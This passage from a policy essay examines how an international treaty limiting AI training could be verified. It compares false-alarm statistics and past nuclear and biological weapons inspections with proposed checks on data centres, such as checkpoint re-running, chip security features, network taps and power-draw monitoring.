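Real searches would sometimes accuse an innocent state, because legitimate activity can look like a violation. Daley recalls that in 1963 seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. An inspector who looks for hidden data centres in electricity records has a similar problem. Data centres draw a high, steady load all day, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do too. The US energy statistics agency has identified 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites in the United States, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts.

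A hypothetical monitoring system detects 90 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of compliant states. If 200 of 1,000 states are cheating, a prior of 20 per cent, the system flags 180 of them and 40 of the 800 compliant states. An alarm is therefore correct in 180 of 220 cases, or 82 per cent.

With a prior of 2 per cent, only 20 of the 1,000 states are cheating, and 18 of them set off an alarm. But 49 of the 980 compliant states also set one off, so only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27 per cent, come from violations. The equipment is as accurate as before, but most of its alarms are now false because so few states are cheating.

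The better an agreement works, the larger the share of alarms that are false, because fewer states are cheating. A government that treated each alarm as proof would then usually be accusing an innocent rival. But if officials got used to dismissing alarms, they might also dismiss a real one.

The sensible response to an alarm is to check again. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the 27 per cent rises to 87 per cent. In the reference agreement, managed access roughly serves as this second check. But the second check has to use different evidence. If analysts mistook a smelter for a data centre because of its electricity records, they will probably make the same mistake when they re-examine those records.

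A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is also much harder to achieve for a whole country than for a single building. Suppose inspectors screen a thousand buildings, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each innocent one. They would get about 50 false alarms from a country that was hiding nothing. To keep the chance of any false alarm in that country to 5 per cent, they would need an error rate of about one in 20,000 per building, assuming the errors were independent.

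Extra layers make this worse unless the parties agree on how to combine them. Suppose the three independent checks, which each detect half of all violations, also each have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If one alarm is enough for an accusation, they detect 87.5 per cent of violations but lead to false accusations against 14 per cent of compliant states. If an accusation requires at least two alarms, false accusations fall to 0.7 per cent, but detection falls to 50 per cent, the same as with a single check. It is probably wiser to let one alarm trigger further inspection and to require more evidence for an accusation.

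### Working around the asymmetry

Harack and colleagues identify three ways verification deals with the difficulty of showing absence. Inspectors base their checks on declarations, search for anything the declarations omit, and track an input that exists in a known, finite quantity.

Declarations help because they replace an open-ended question with a limited list of definite claims. Harack and colleagues note that it is very difficult to tell reliably what kind of work machines are doing from data on how the hardware is used, even when there is a lot of data and nobody is trying to hide the work. An inspector with a declaration has the easier task of checking whether the data fit the one job the state says it ran. This assumes that the declaration is specific enough to be shown wrong and that inspectors can compare it with what the machines did. Checking declarations gives no assurance about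 a centre the state has not declared.

The search for omissions is meant to fill that gap and to discourage states from leaving anything out. It assumes that a hidden programme leaves traces, that inspectors are allowed to follow them up, and that somebody can reasonably estimate how often the search would find a deliberately concealed programme. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how strong the evidence of absence is when a search finds nothing.

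Researchers have proposed many ways to search but made few such estimates. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 candidate mechanisms, including a group aimed at covert projects, and ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight earlier proposals and found that the proposals focus more on keeping monitored facilities within the rules than on finding hidden ones. They think the search for hidden facilities is the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous work needs fewer chips. They do not conclude that research should focus on that search, because progress there may be harder.

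Inspectors can avoid part of this difficulty by accounting for a finite input, such as chips. The presence of a chip is easier to establish than the absence of a programme, and each chip they count lowers the limit on how many could be hidden, even in buildings they have never entered.

This assumes that inspectors know the true total, which they would not if some production were secret. Harack and colleagues reply that secret production is also limited, because a country cannot use the same money and skilled people in both known and hidden factories. They think it may still be possible to estimate roughly how large the error in the total could be.

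It also assumes that the chips missed are too few to matter. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The rest would be 15,000 chips in every million. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a violator would need only about 3,600 chips after two years to repeat the 10^26-operation run described earlier.

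## What past inspections found and missed

Historians can now compare what weapons inspectors reported in several countries with what the governments there were doing. Inspectors missed a large hidden nuclear programme in Iraq before 1991. By 2003 Iraq no longer had one, but the inspectors who found nothing could not persuade the governments that went to war. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme that no inspector had the right to look for. South Africa built and dismantled nuclear bombs in secret, and then had to convince others that none were left.

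### Iraq before 1991

Iraq has been a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. States that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and must place all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. Iraq declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, all at its Tuwaitha research centre. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that inspectors visited these facilities twice a year. The facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, and nobody inspected the rest.

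Within those limits, the inspectors' information was accurate. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, they returned to look for the declared reactor fuel and quickly found most of it. Iraqi staff had moved some of the highly enriched uranium during the bombing and buried it in farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where.

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and sent the IAEA to check. Iraq first denied having any weapons-usable material, then nine days later admitted to some material and facilities that the agency had not known about. The first team arrived in May and found buildings stripped of equipment. Some looked as though someone had wrecked them further after the air raids and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed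 a huge electrical supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which made no sense for that purpose.

Intelligence then explained much of what the inspectors had not understood. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left. The discs turned out to be magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium electromagnetically. American experts who had worked with calutrons during the Second World War studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. In June a second team traced the magnets to a military camp, where guards refused to let them in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others drove after it and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

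On 7 July Iraq declared three methods of enriching uranium. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September inspectors seized documents in Baghdad that included a progress report on designing a bomb.

Even this account was incomplete. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government then said he had ordered officials to withhold information, and invited the IAEA to collect it. The agency learned that shortly after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from highly enriched uranium that it had declared. Inspectors had been checking this uranium and had confirmed that the declaration was correct, but they visited only every six months. Iraq would still have had to solve several technical problems, but it might have had time to do so before anyone noticed that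 the uranium was missing.

The law did not limit the agency to inspecting what Iraq declared. When governments negotiated the standard inspection agreement in the early 1970s, they rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to material that a state had reported. But for two decades the agency had judged one facility at a time and had not searched for undeclared material elsewhere in a country.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

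After the war the Security Council put the burden of proof on Iraq. As the Arms Control Association explains, the government had to make full declarations, inspectors had to verify them, and the lifting of economic sanctions depended on the result. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons, while a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

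Iraq kept changing its declarations as inspectors found more. Scholars who have studied Iraqi state records that American-led forces captured in 2003 conclude that Saddam Hussein publicly admitted what his opponents already knew about and secretly destroyed the rest. The destruction was real disarmament, but no inspector saw it, and Iraq could not later show how much it had destroyed.

Inspectors saw far more than they had before the war, though often only after a confrontation. The IAEA (1997) told the Security Council that joint teams had carried out more than 40 inspections since 1996 at sites with relevant equipment or skills, and had found no sign of prohibited material or activity. Teams also searched two sites south of Lake Tharthar to check Iraq's claims about equipment it had destroyed. *L'AIEA en Iraq* (Dillon, 2002) reports that in 1997 the agency had a coherent picture of the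 programme and saw nothing to suggest that Iraq had made a nuclear weapon.

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 because American and British air strikes were imminent. The IAEA later reported that by then it had dismantled the nuclear programme. Nobody inspected Iraq for almost four years, so when inspectors returned in late 2002, they had to find out whether Iraq had restarted the programme. By the end of January 2003, they had carried out 139 nuclear inspections at about 106 places, including buildings that Iraq had put up or altered since 1998, and found no prohibited nuclear activity. Kelley (2023), a former inspector, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Iraq was cooperating extensively by this time, and that the agency documented thoroughly that Iraq had no nuclear programme.

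Inspectors had more trouble with the other weapons. Early in 2003 Iraq dug up eight intact bombs of a type it had built to carry biological agents. To work out how many were missing, inspectors needed to know how many Iraq had ever made. The invasion began on 19 March. Agnew (2007) notes in *Iraqi Weapons Inspections* that nobody ever found large quantities of the weapons that had been the stated reason for war.

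It seems strange that Saddam obstructed inspectors for years if he had so little to hide. The usual explanation is that he wanted his enemies to suspect he still had weapons, a strategy scholars call deterrence by doubt. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that in the late 1990s Saddam was instead protecting the security organisations that kept him in power and alive. By then UNSCOM had begun to investigate Iraq's concealment methods, which took inspectors into those organisations. Anyone who learned how the organisations moved documents and protected buildings would also have learned a good deal about how to attack Saddam. Koblentz argues that outsiders badly underestimated how much Saddam feared for his personal safety.

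If this is right, Saddam would have blocked those inspections whether or not he had weapons, so his obstruction was poor evidence of a hidden arsenal, although many people took it as strong evidence. He may also have misjudged what his opponents knew. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam knew the state of his own programmes and felt that the United States must know it too. If so, he had little reason to work hard at proving it.

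Probably no inspection report could have prevented the war. Removing Saddam had been an American aim since the 1990s, and Iraq had lied about its weapons so often that a suspicious government could dismiss the inspectors' failure to find any. But a complete record of what Iraq had destroyed in 1991 would have left governments much less to argue about.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

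The Soviet Union was a founding party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. By joining, it claimed to have no offensive programme. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect, so other governments had to rely on their own intelligence and on what Moscow chose to tell them. From 1987, parties exchanged information about certain laboratories every year, but nobody verified it.

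Meanwhile the Soviet government had expanded its weapons work, much of it in a network of institutes called Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and other medical products. The cover was convincing because the institutes did some of this civilian work, using much the same equipment and skills as the weapons work.

The clearest outward sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found their account plausible. Outsiders could not determine the cause without access to the city.

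Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments pressed Moscow on what he had told them, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the institutes. Their hosts denied everything, but the experts came away more suspicious, partly because some equipment was hard to explain as civilian. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed. The same year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States and gave an insider's account of it.

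Physical evidence then confirmed part of the account. American and Russian researchers worked out where the Sverdlovsk victims had been in early April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip of the city directly downwind of the military compound. This evidence had existed since 1979, but outside investigators could not collect it for thirteen years.

Inspectors in Iraq had looked in the wrong places, but in this case nobody had a right to inspect, and a very large programme lasted well over a decade after the treaty took effect. The experts who finally got in knew where to go mainly because an insider had told them.

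### South Africa

South Africa wanted other states to believe that it had disarmed. It had built nuclear weapons in the 1980s and secretly dismantled them by 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993. Kelley counts seven explosive devices, while de Klerk spoke of six finished devices out of a planned seven.

South Africa's government invited the IAEA to visit every site associated with the programme, though no Security Council resolution compelled it to. Kelley writes that South Africa saw openness as in its own interest, and that other governments accepted this. A few people investigated the weapons themselves through cooperative visits and analysis, which was very different from the huge operation in Iraq at the same time.

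Inspectors had to determine whether South Africa had accounted for all its highly enriched uranium, and whether its government had told the truth about how it developed, deployed and destroyed its bombs. To check the uranium, they could estimate how much the country had produced and compare this with what it still had and what it had used. Kelley describes this work as complicated but well within the abilities of the agency's accountants. Checking the government's account was much harder, because it had destroyed most of the hardware and records before inspectors arrived.

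The agency found no sign that the account was incomplete, and nothing made public since then contradicts that finding. The uranium mattered most because nobody could build another bomb without it. Inspectors who had accounted for it could therefore tolerate some gaps in the history of the weapons. Accounting for AI chips follows the same reasoning.

South Africa also benefited from trust, and kept large amounts of highly enriched uranium under ordinary inspection. Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme a decade later, was trusted less, and the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Kelley points out that the IAEA applies the same rules to every country, and that the extra demands on Libya came from outside governments.

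### How nuclear inspections changed

The discoveries in Iraq led the IAEA's member states to insist that inspectors look for undeclared work as well. The agency already had the formal right to demand a special inspection of an undeclared site. But when it asked to see two sites in North Korea in 1993, after finding inconsistencies in the country's declarations, North Korea refused. Kelley thinks the agency has in practice forfeited this right by hardly ever using it, partly because each demand risks a diplomatic crisis.

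The IAEA wanted access that it could request without accusing anyone. It started a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states may sign in addition to their existing one. A state that signs must give the IAEA information about, and access to, every building on a nuclear site. It must also report research connected with producing nuclear fuel, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment. Inspectors can also collect environmental samples outside declared locations.

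Inspectors typically take an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a clean cloth. A laboratory then looks for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium and measures the proportions of their isotopes. Enrichment changes those proportions, so a single particle can reveal that someone handled enriched uranium in a room that supposedly never contained any. The particles are hard to clean up completely. The IAEA found uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, although Iran had tried to sanitise them. The agency concluded that the locations had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

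The IAEA believes that if it had held these powers in 1991, it would have prevented Iraq from doing most of its hidden work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, because inspectors were already visiting the buildings next door. But Tarmiya was a separate site, and inspectors would have needed a reason to go there. The agency now looks for such reasons by studying a country's nuclear activities as a whole, including what it buys. PNNL, an American government laboratory that trains safeguards staff, also concludes from Iraq's case that inspectors need to follow procurement and talk to the people involved.

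If a state has both the standard agreement and the protocol, the IAEA can draw the broader conclusion that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must first complete all its evaluations and find no indication of diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared places, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. If it has not finished looking for undeclared activities, it concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities.

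The IAEA reviews the broader conclusion every year. The conclusion concerns nuclear material, so it does not rule out designing a bomb on a computer, and it does not predict what a government will do next year. Its authority depends on how much information and access the agency has, which is why the agency offers assurance about undeclared activities only for states with both agreements.

The IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for fewer than half of the states with comprehensive agreements. In 2024, 182 states had these agreements, and 137 of them also had the protocol. The IAEA drew the conclusion for 75 states that year, including Morocco for the first time. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the total was still 75 in 2025 and that the agency was still evaluating another 63 states.

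A state can lack the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. The agency could not draw it for Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material, although they found nothing that raised a proliferation concern. For Iran, the agency could not reach any conclusion about the material previously declared at several facilities. Losing access was enough to end the assurance in both countries, whatever inspectors had found in earlier years.

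### What made absence believable, and whether AI has it

Cooperation, records, physical traces and time helped inspectors in these cases to show that a programme did not exist or had ended.

Cooperation mattered most in South Africa, where officials volunteered the kind of information that inspectors in Iraq had to search for. Iraq also cooperated in 2003, but this did little good after twelve years of evasion. Cooperation is technically possible for AI too, but governments might not choose it if inspectors could see secret work unrelated to the agreement. Koblentz's account of Saddam suggests that a state may have strong reasons to refuse cooperation even when it is complying.

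Records are easier to keep in a data centre than in a bomb factory, because a data centre can automatically log which jobs ran, when they ran and on how many chips. But people can also rewrite or invent these logs without leaving the signs that a forged paper archive might show. The tamper-evident records in Daley's proposal address this problem, but they cannot show what a laboratory trained before they were installed.

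Kelley's first lesson from his inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. A government that secretly deleted a forbidden model before joining an agreement would repeat Iraq's mistake of 1991, because it would have disarmed, in a sense, but could not prove it.

AI differs most from nuclear material in its physical traces, because a calculation leaves nothing like a uranium particle. If an operator removes the chips from a building and wipes the disks, an inspector who arrives a year later cannot swab the walls to learn what model the chips trained. A hidden computing centre's electricity supply could still raise suspicion. At Tarmiya, inspectors first became suspicious because the supply was too large for a transformer factory. But at a computing centre they would learn only that somebody had used a lot of power, probably for computing,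 whereas uranium particles can show what kind of work took place.

A further difficulty is that a state can hand over a model and keep an identical copy, which it cannot do with plutonium. The closest nuclear parallel comes from Libya. Western intelligence agencies knew a good deal about Libya's dealings with the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but Kelley reports that they were all surprised to learn that Libya also had drawings and instructions for a nuclear explosive device. Nobody could be sure of finding every copy of the drawings. Two inspectors from nuclear-armed states, cleared to read the documents, studied what the design required and then searched Libya for the means to build it.

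This worked because the drawings were useless without enriched uranium and specialised workshops. Inspectors could take the same approach with AI by looking for chips instead of files. The search would work well against a state that still had to train its model, because training takes a great many chips. It would be much less reassuring if the state already had a finished model, which can run on far fewer.

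Nuclear inspectors had years to compare documents, samples and testimony, and insiders had time to come forward. The IAEA began work in Iraq in May 1991, learned about Iraq's crash effort to build a nuclear weapon only in August 1995, and reported its overall conclusions in October 1997. A large AI training run may take three months. Inspectors could still spend years establishing what a state had done, which might help deter cheating, but they would often be too late to give warning.

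Slow inspections are also less of a problem with nuclear material because the physics of a bomb does not change, so the agency can use 8 kilograms of plutonium as its planning figure every year. But the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. An inspectorate that took six years to become confident might find that it had been looking for a programme many times larger than a dangerous one now needs to be.

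### Is the nuclear comparison encouraging?

Baker (2023) made an early case for optimism in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker compared three groups of agreements: those that stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons, those that limited American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those that ban nuclear tests. The strongest widely used inspection system in each group had no known major failures. Weaker earlier systems had repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities, although in each case the weapons programme was exposed or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

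Baker then considered rules on training AI models with thousands of specialised chips, where mechanisms built into the chips would check compliance. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators had managed. For example, companies might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to share the locations of nuclear weapon bases. He thought it essential that engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and that governments set up an initial system whose gaps they could close quickly if they later found the political will.

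The nuclear record of "no known major failures" is less reassuring than it may sound. Baker himself counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems. If there were three, a system that caught only half of all violations would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three. The count also leaves out any violation that nobody has discovered.

Later work also changed the assumptions about AI. Two years after Baker's paper, Harack and colleagues planned for dispersed training and fast-improving algorithms, which both make undeclared sites more important than they were in Baker's comparison, which was based on thousands of chips in data centres. They still thought compliance with rules on data centres could be verified within a few years, but they relied on special verification equipment and a jointly checked data centre, and did not assume that chips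 could monitor their own use. A later proposal by Baker, Kulp and other colleagues likewise made chip mechanisms only one of its six layers.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that AI verification proposals emphasise monitored facilities. IAEA inspections before 1991 had a similar emphasis, so researchers may be repeating the nuclear inspectors' early mistake.

Baker's advice to begin with a limited system has good historical support, since each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. Applying it to AI raises two difficulties. The first is that inspectors may not be able to regain rights they lack at the start. Kelley warns that rights are hard to recover once given away, and the IAEA's special inspections suggest that inspectors can lose a right simply by not using it. A new AI inspectorate would therefore do well to make intrusive visits early and routinely, before a request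 for one looks like an accusation. The second is that governments strengthened nuclear inspections only after discovering how close Iraq had come to a bomb. They could learn from that failure because Iraq had not finished. If the sceptics are right that one missed AI programme could do irreversible harm, governments would have to close the gaps without such a warning.

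## Checking what known computing centres are used for

A new AI inspectorate would probably start with the sites a state has declared, as nuclear inspectors did. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but visiting a data centre reveals very little about its use, because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

Suppose a company declares a training run under the reference agreement. The run will use ten thousand of the chips from the earlier example for ninety days, for a total of just over 3 × 10^25 operations. The centre has twelve thousand chips in all. Inspectors need to find out whether the company did the run it described and whether the chips did anything else.

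### Following one declared run

The company starts by giving the inspectors hashes of its code, its training data and the untrained model. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. Every hour during the training run, the company saves a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, and hands over its hash too. The inspectors learn nothing about the model from the hashes, but the company can no longer change its record of the run without their noticing.

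Inspectors then pick pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random. For each pair, the company supplies the earlier checkpoint with the code and data for the hour between the two, and the inspectors confirm that these files match the hashes. A computer that both sides trust repeats that hour of training. If the declaration is true, the result should match the later checkpoint.

Ninety days contain 2,160 such hours. If the company had fabricated 5 per cent of them, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fabricated hour. Re-running those 60 hours would take less than 3 per cent of the original computing, or fewer than 300 chips working throughout the ninety days. If the company had fabricated only 1 per cent, the chance would be a little under half.

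Running the same computation twice rarely gives exactly the same result, because the result depends on the type of chip and on small random variations in the hardware. Inspectors therefore have to allow enough difference to avoid accusing honest companies, but not so much that cheating goes undetected. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments the random variation was small compared with the differences caused by cheating.

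A match also doesn't rule out that the company forged a record that passes the test without doing the work. To make forgery harder, inspectors can require the company to start the model from verifiably random numbers and train it on data in a verifiably random order. They can also check that each checkpoint performs especially well on the latest training data, as real models do. A company might instead join pieces of different runs into one record. The only discrepancies would be at the joins, which a random sample would probably miss, so Baker and colleagues suggest running tests that need little computation on every segment.

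Researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments, and nobody has proved that they rule out every forgery. A random data order is also impossible when the model generates its own data during training, as reasoning models often do.

Finally, the reported work has to add up to the centre's capacity. Twelve thousand chips provide 25.9 million chip-hours in ninety days, and the declared run takes 21.6 million. If customer services account for another 4 million, about 320,000 chip-hours are left. At the same efficiency, that is enough for 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than 2 per cent of the illustrative threshold of 3 × 10^25. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies do a similar calculation for each customer, using allocation logs and bills. The companies would have to share information to catch a customer who spread work among several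 of them.

The sum is accurate only if the hours claimed for each job are accurate. If the declared run needed only 80 per cent of its claimed hours, the company would have another 4.3 million chip-hours to use secretly. That is enough for about 6 × 10^24 operations, and five such centres working together could pass the threshold. Inspectors can look for jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, but they need to know how fast those jobs should run. Baker and colleagues note that AI chips run at between less than 1 per cent and around 90 per cent of capacity, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

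Almost all the evidence so far comes from the company. The three technical layers that Baker and colleagues propose would give inspectors evidence from the machines themselves.

### Security features inside chips

A chip with secure boot starts only with an approved version of its basic software. In principle, that software could monitor the code, data and models the chip handles, and issue a signed certificate showing how the chip produced a particular model or answer. It would also have to keep a secure count of its certificates so that the operator could not delete one unnoticed.

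Some chips also offer Confidential Computing, which lets several parties supply encrypted data to a program they have all approved. Inspectors could use it to test a company's model without seeing the model or revealing the test questions to the company. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

That pilot shows that the method can work among willing partners. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to rely on chips held by a rival, and perhaps designed by the rival's own companies. They would have to trust the designer, the manufacturer and that the key each chip uses to sign its certificates had stayed secret.

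Commercial chips give little reason to trust their security. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, despite its high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 alone in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers can correct some flaws with new software, but usually cannot repair the hardware once it has left the factory. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

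The main unsolved problem is to build a fast AI chip whose security features survive attack by the government that controls the chip. Even with such a chip, the monitoring software would have to recognise models and data that an operator had disguised, which Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem.

### Taps on the network between chips

Chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly. A network tap copies some of this traffic, and inspectors compare the copy with the traffic the declared job should have produced. The inspectors need to know that the tap records faithfully and that the chips have no other way to communicate, while the operator needs to know that the tap does not leak secrets or sabotage the centre.

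Inspectors would learn the most by tapping each chip's data links, but these carry terabytes every second, and chipmakers often build them into the same package as the chip. Links between servers carry closer to 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to reach, though they show less of what each chip is doing. A tap on either kind of link would fill a one-terabyte disk in about 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep only a random sample or process the data on the spot.

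The harder problem for inspectors is showing from the traffic that the chips ran only the declared program. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has solved this.

Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the traffic so that inspectors have less to interpret. For example, groups of 128 chips could communicate freely within each group but have only a narrow connection to the outside, with enough capacity for text answers but too little for the data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the wiring but not the code. This would suit a centre that had declared only inference, but it would not help inspectors check a declared training run. It would also become less reliable as developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

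Another option is to monitor only the data entering and leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would hash all the traffic on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but could later pick some and require the operator to produce the original data and repeat the calculation in a secure facility.

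The gateway avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. Passive glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so the operator can see everything sent to the inspectors and check that it consists only of correct hashes. The gateway also adjusts each message's timing and rewrites parts of its addressing information, because an operator could use either to smuggle data out.

Random checks are efficient here as well. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. But if a cheat needed to falsify only ten records in a million, the same number of checks would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding one.

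The gateway is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the building, so such a run could still take place inside. It also works only if guards or cameras ensure that nothing leaves by another route. Cankaya and colleagues leave the re-running of challenged work to other researchers. They have specified the gateway but not yet built it, and they expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months.

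### Power meters and other sensors

External sensors measure a chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors can add these sensors to existing data centres and use the readings to try to infer what kind of work a chip is doing, or how much. They have to trust the sensor and its installation, but not the chip.

The best measurements so far concern what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detection software learned only from recordings of permitted work, either running a finished model (inference) or sitting idle, so it needed no examples of cheating. It raised an alarm at anything unfamiliar. Kimpson then hid 188 bursts of training, the shortest lasting about five seconds, inside work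 declared as inference. The software caught every one, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. But if each of a centre's 10,000 chips produced false alarms at the observed rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating anything, and Kimpson did not test that. Less than half an hour of the permitted work on the test day was actual inference. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but the true false-alarm rate during inference could still be as high as six an hour.

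Moreover, an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor raised alarms almost continuously during ordinary non-AI calculations that were not in the declaration.

Kimpson's most troubling result is that the monitor can fail when training gets into the recordings of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. When training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed the hidden run that most resembled permitted work. False alarms did not increase, so they would not have warned inspectors of the fault. If inspectors had tested the monitor by running some training themselves, they would not have found the fault either, because the monitor still recognised ordinary training. Inspectors would need to control what the chips do during recording and test the monitor with examples that are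 hard to detect.

Other researchers have used labelled examples to teach software to recognise AI training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) also measured current, and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy on families of models that the software had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98 per cent using readings from the chips, which a dishonest operator might be able to falsify. Both teams also tested the software on training disguised in ways it had not learned to recognise. Against one type of disguise, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent in the first study and to 43 per cent in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp raised it back to at least 98 per cent by adding another test.

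Kimpson did not try that type of disguise, and none of the simulated cheats in the experiment adapted to the detector. The model had 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The results show that a chip's electrical current carries useful information about its work, but they do not give a detection rate for a government trying to hide training among thousands of chips.

It is harder to tell from power use how much calculation took place. The basic relation is simple:

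energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The overhead includes cooling and the power that idle chips draw. But the energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic and on how the operator runs the chip, and a meter shows only the total. An operator could do the declared work more cheaply than inspectors expect and spend the saved energy on something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on how much work could be hidden in this way:

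hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about the energy of declared work + uncertainty about overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into whatever machine time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to estimate an upper limit on hidden work, as a share of the machine's full capacity. With a power meter alone, the limit was 1.16 in the worst case, which assumes that everything goes as well as possible for the cheat. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster type of arithmetic than the declared work. A schedule that they designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41. With the strictest additional conditions, including re-running declared work under the settings that inspectors had observed, the limit fell to 0.059.

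The amounts below apply these shares to the chips in the earlier example. They are only an illustration, because other chips may behave differently from the A100.

| Share of capacity hidden | Hidden operations in 90 days, 10,000 chips | Hidden operations in 90 days, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (power meter alone, worst case) | 9.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| 0.41 (schedule that matches expected energy) | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
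| 0.059 (strictest conditions) | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

With a threshold of 3 × 10^25, a power meter alone would be inadequate even at the smaller centre. The strictest conditions would be enough there, but not at the larger centre, where 6 per cent of the computing is still a lot. Power meters are therefore more useful for supporting other checks than for replacing them.

### A data centre that both sides trust

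Re-running sampled work requires a computer that can hold a company's most valuable secrets without leaking them to a rival government. The company won't send its model to a machine the inspectors control, but if the company controls the machine, the inspectors can't rely on the result.

Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre. Both governments would check its hardware and software, and it would then run tests on private data without revealing the data to either. Simpler verification hardware in ordinary data centres would record what the chips there did, and the shared centre would check whether those records matched the declarations.

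Baker and colleagues explain how two rivals could divide control of a similar but smaller facility. The verifying state would supply, secure and operate the chips, so that it could trust the results. The inspected state would control the space around the chips, supervising the operators, blocking radio signals and searching people for storage devices as they left. Large amounts of data could go in, but only a small, agreed amount could come out, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

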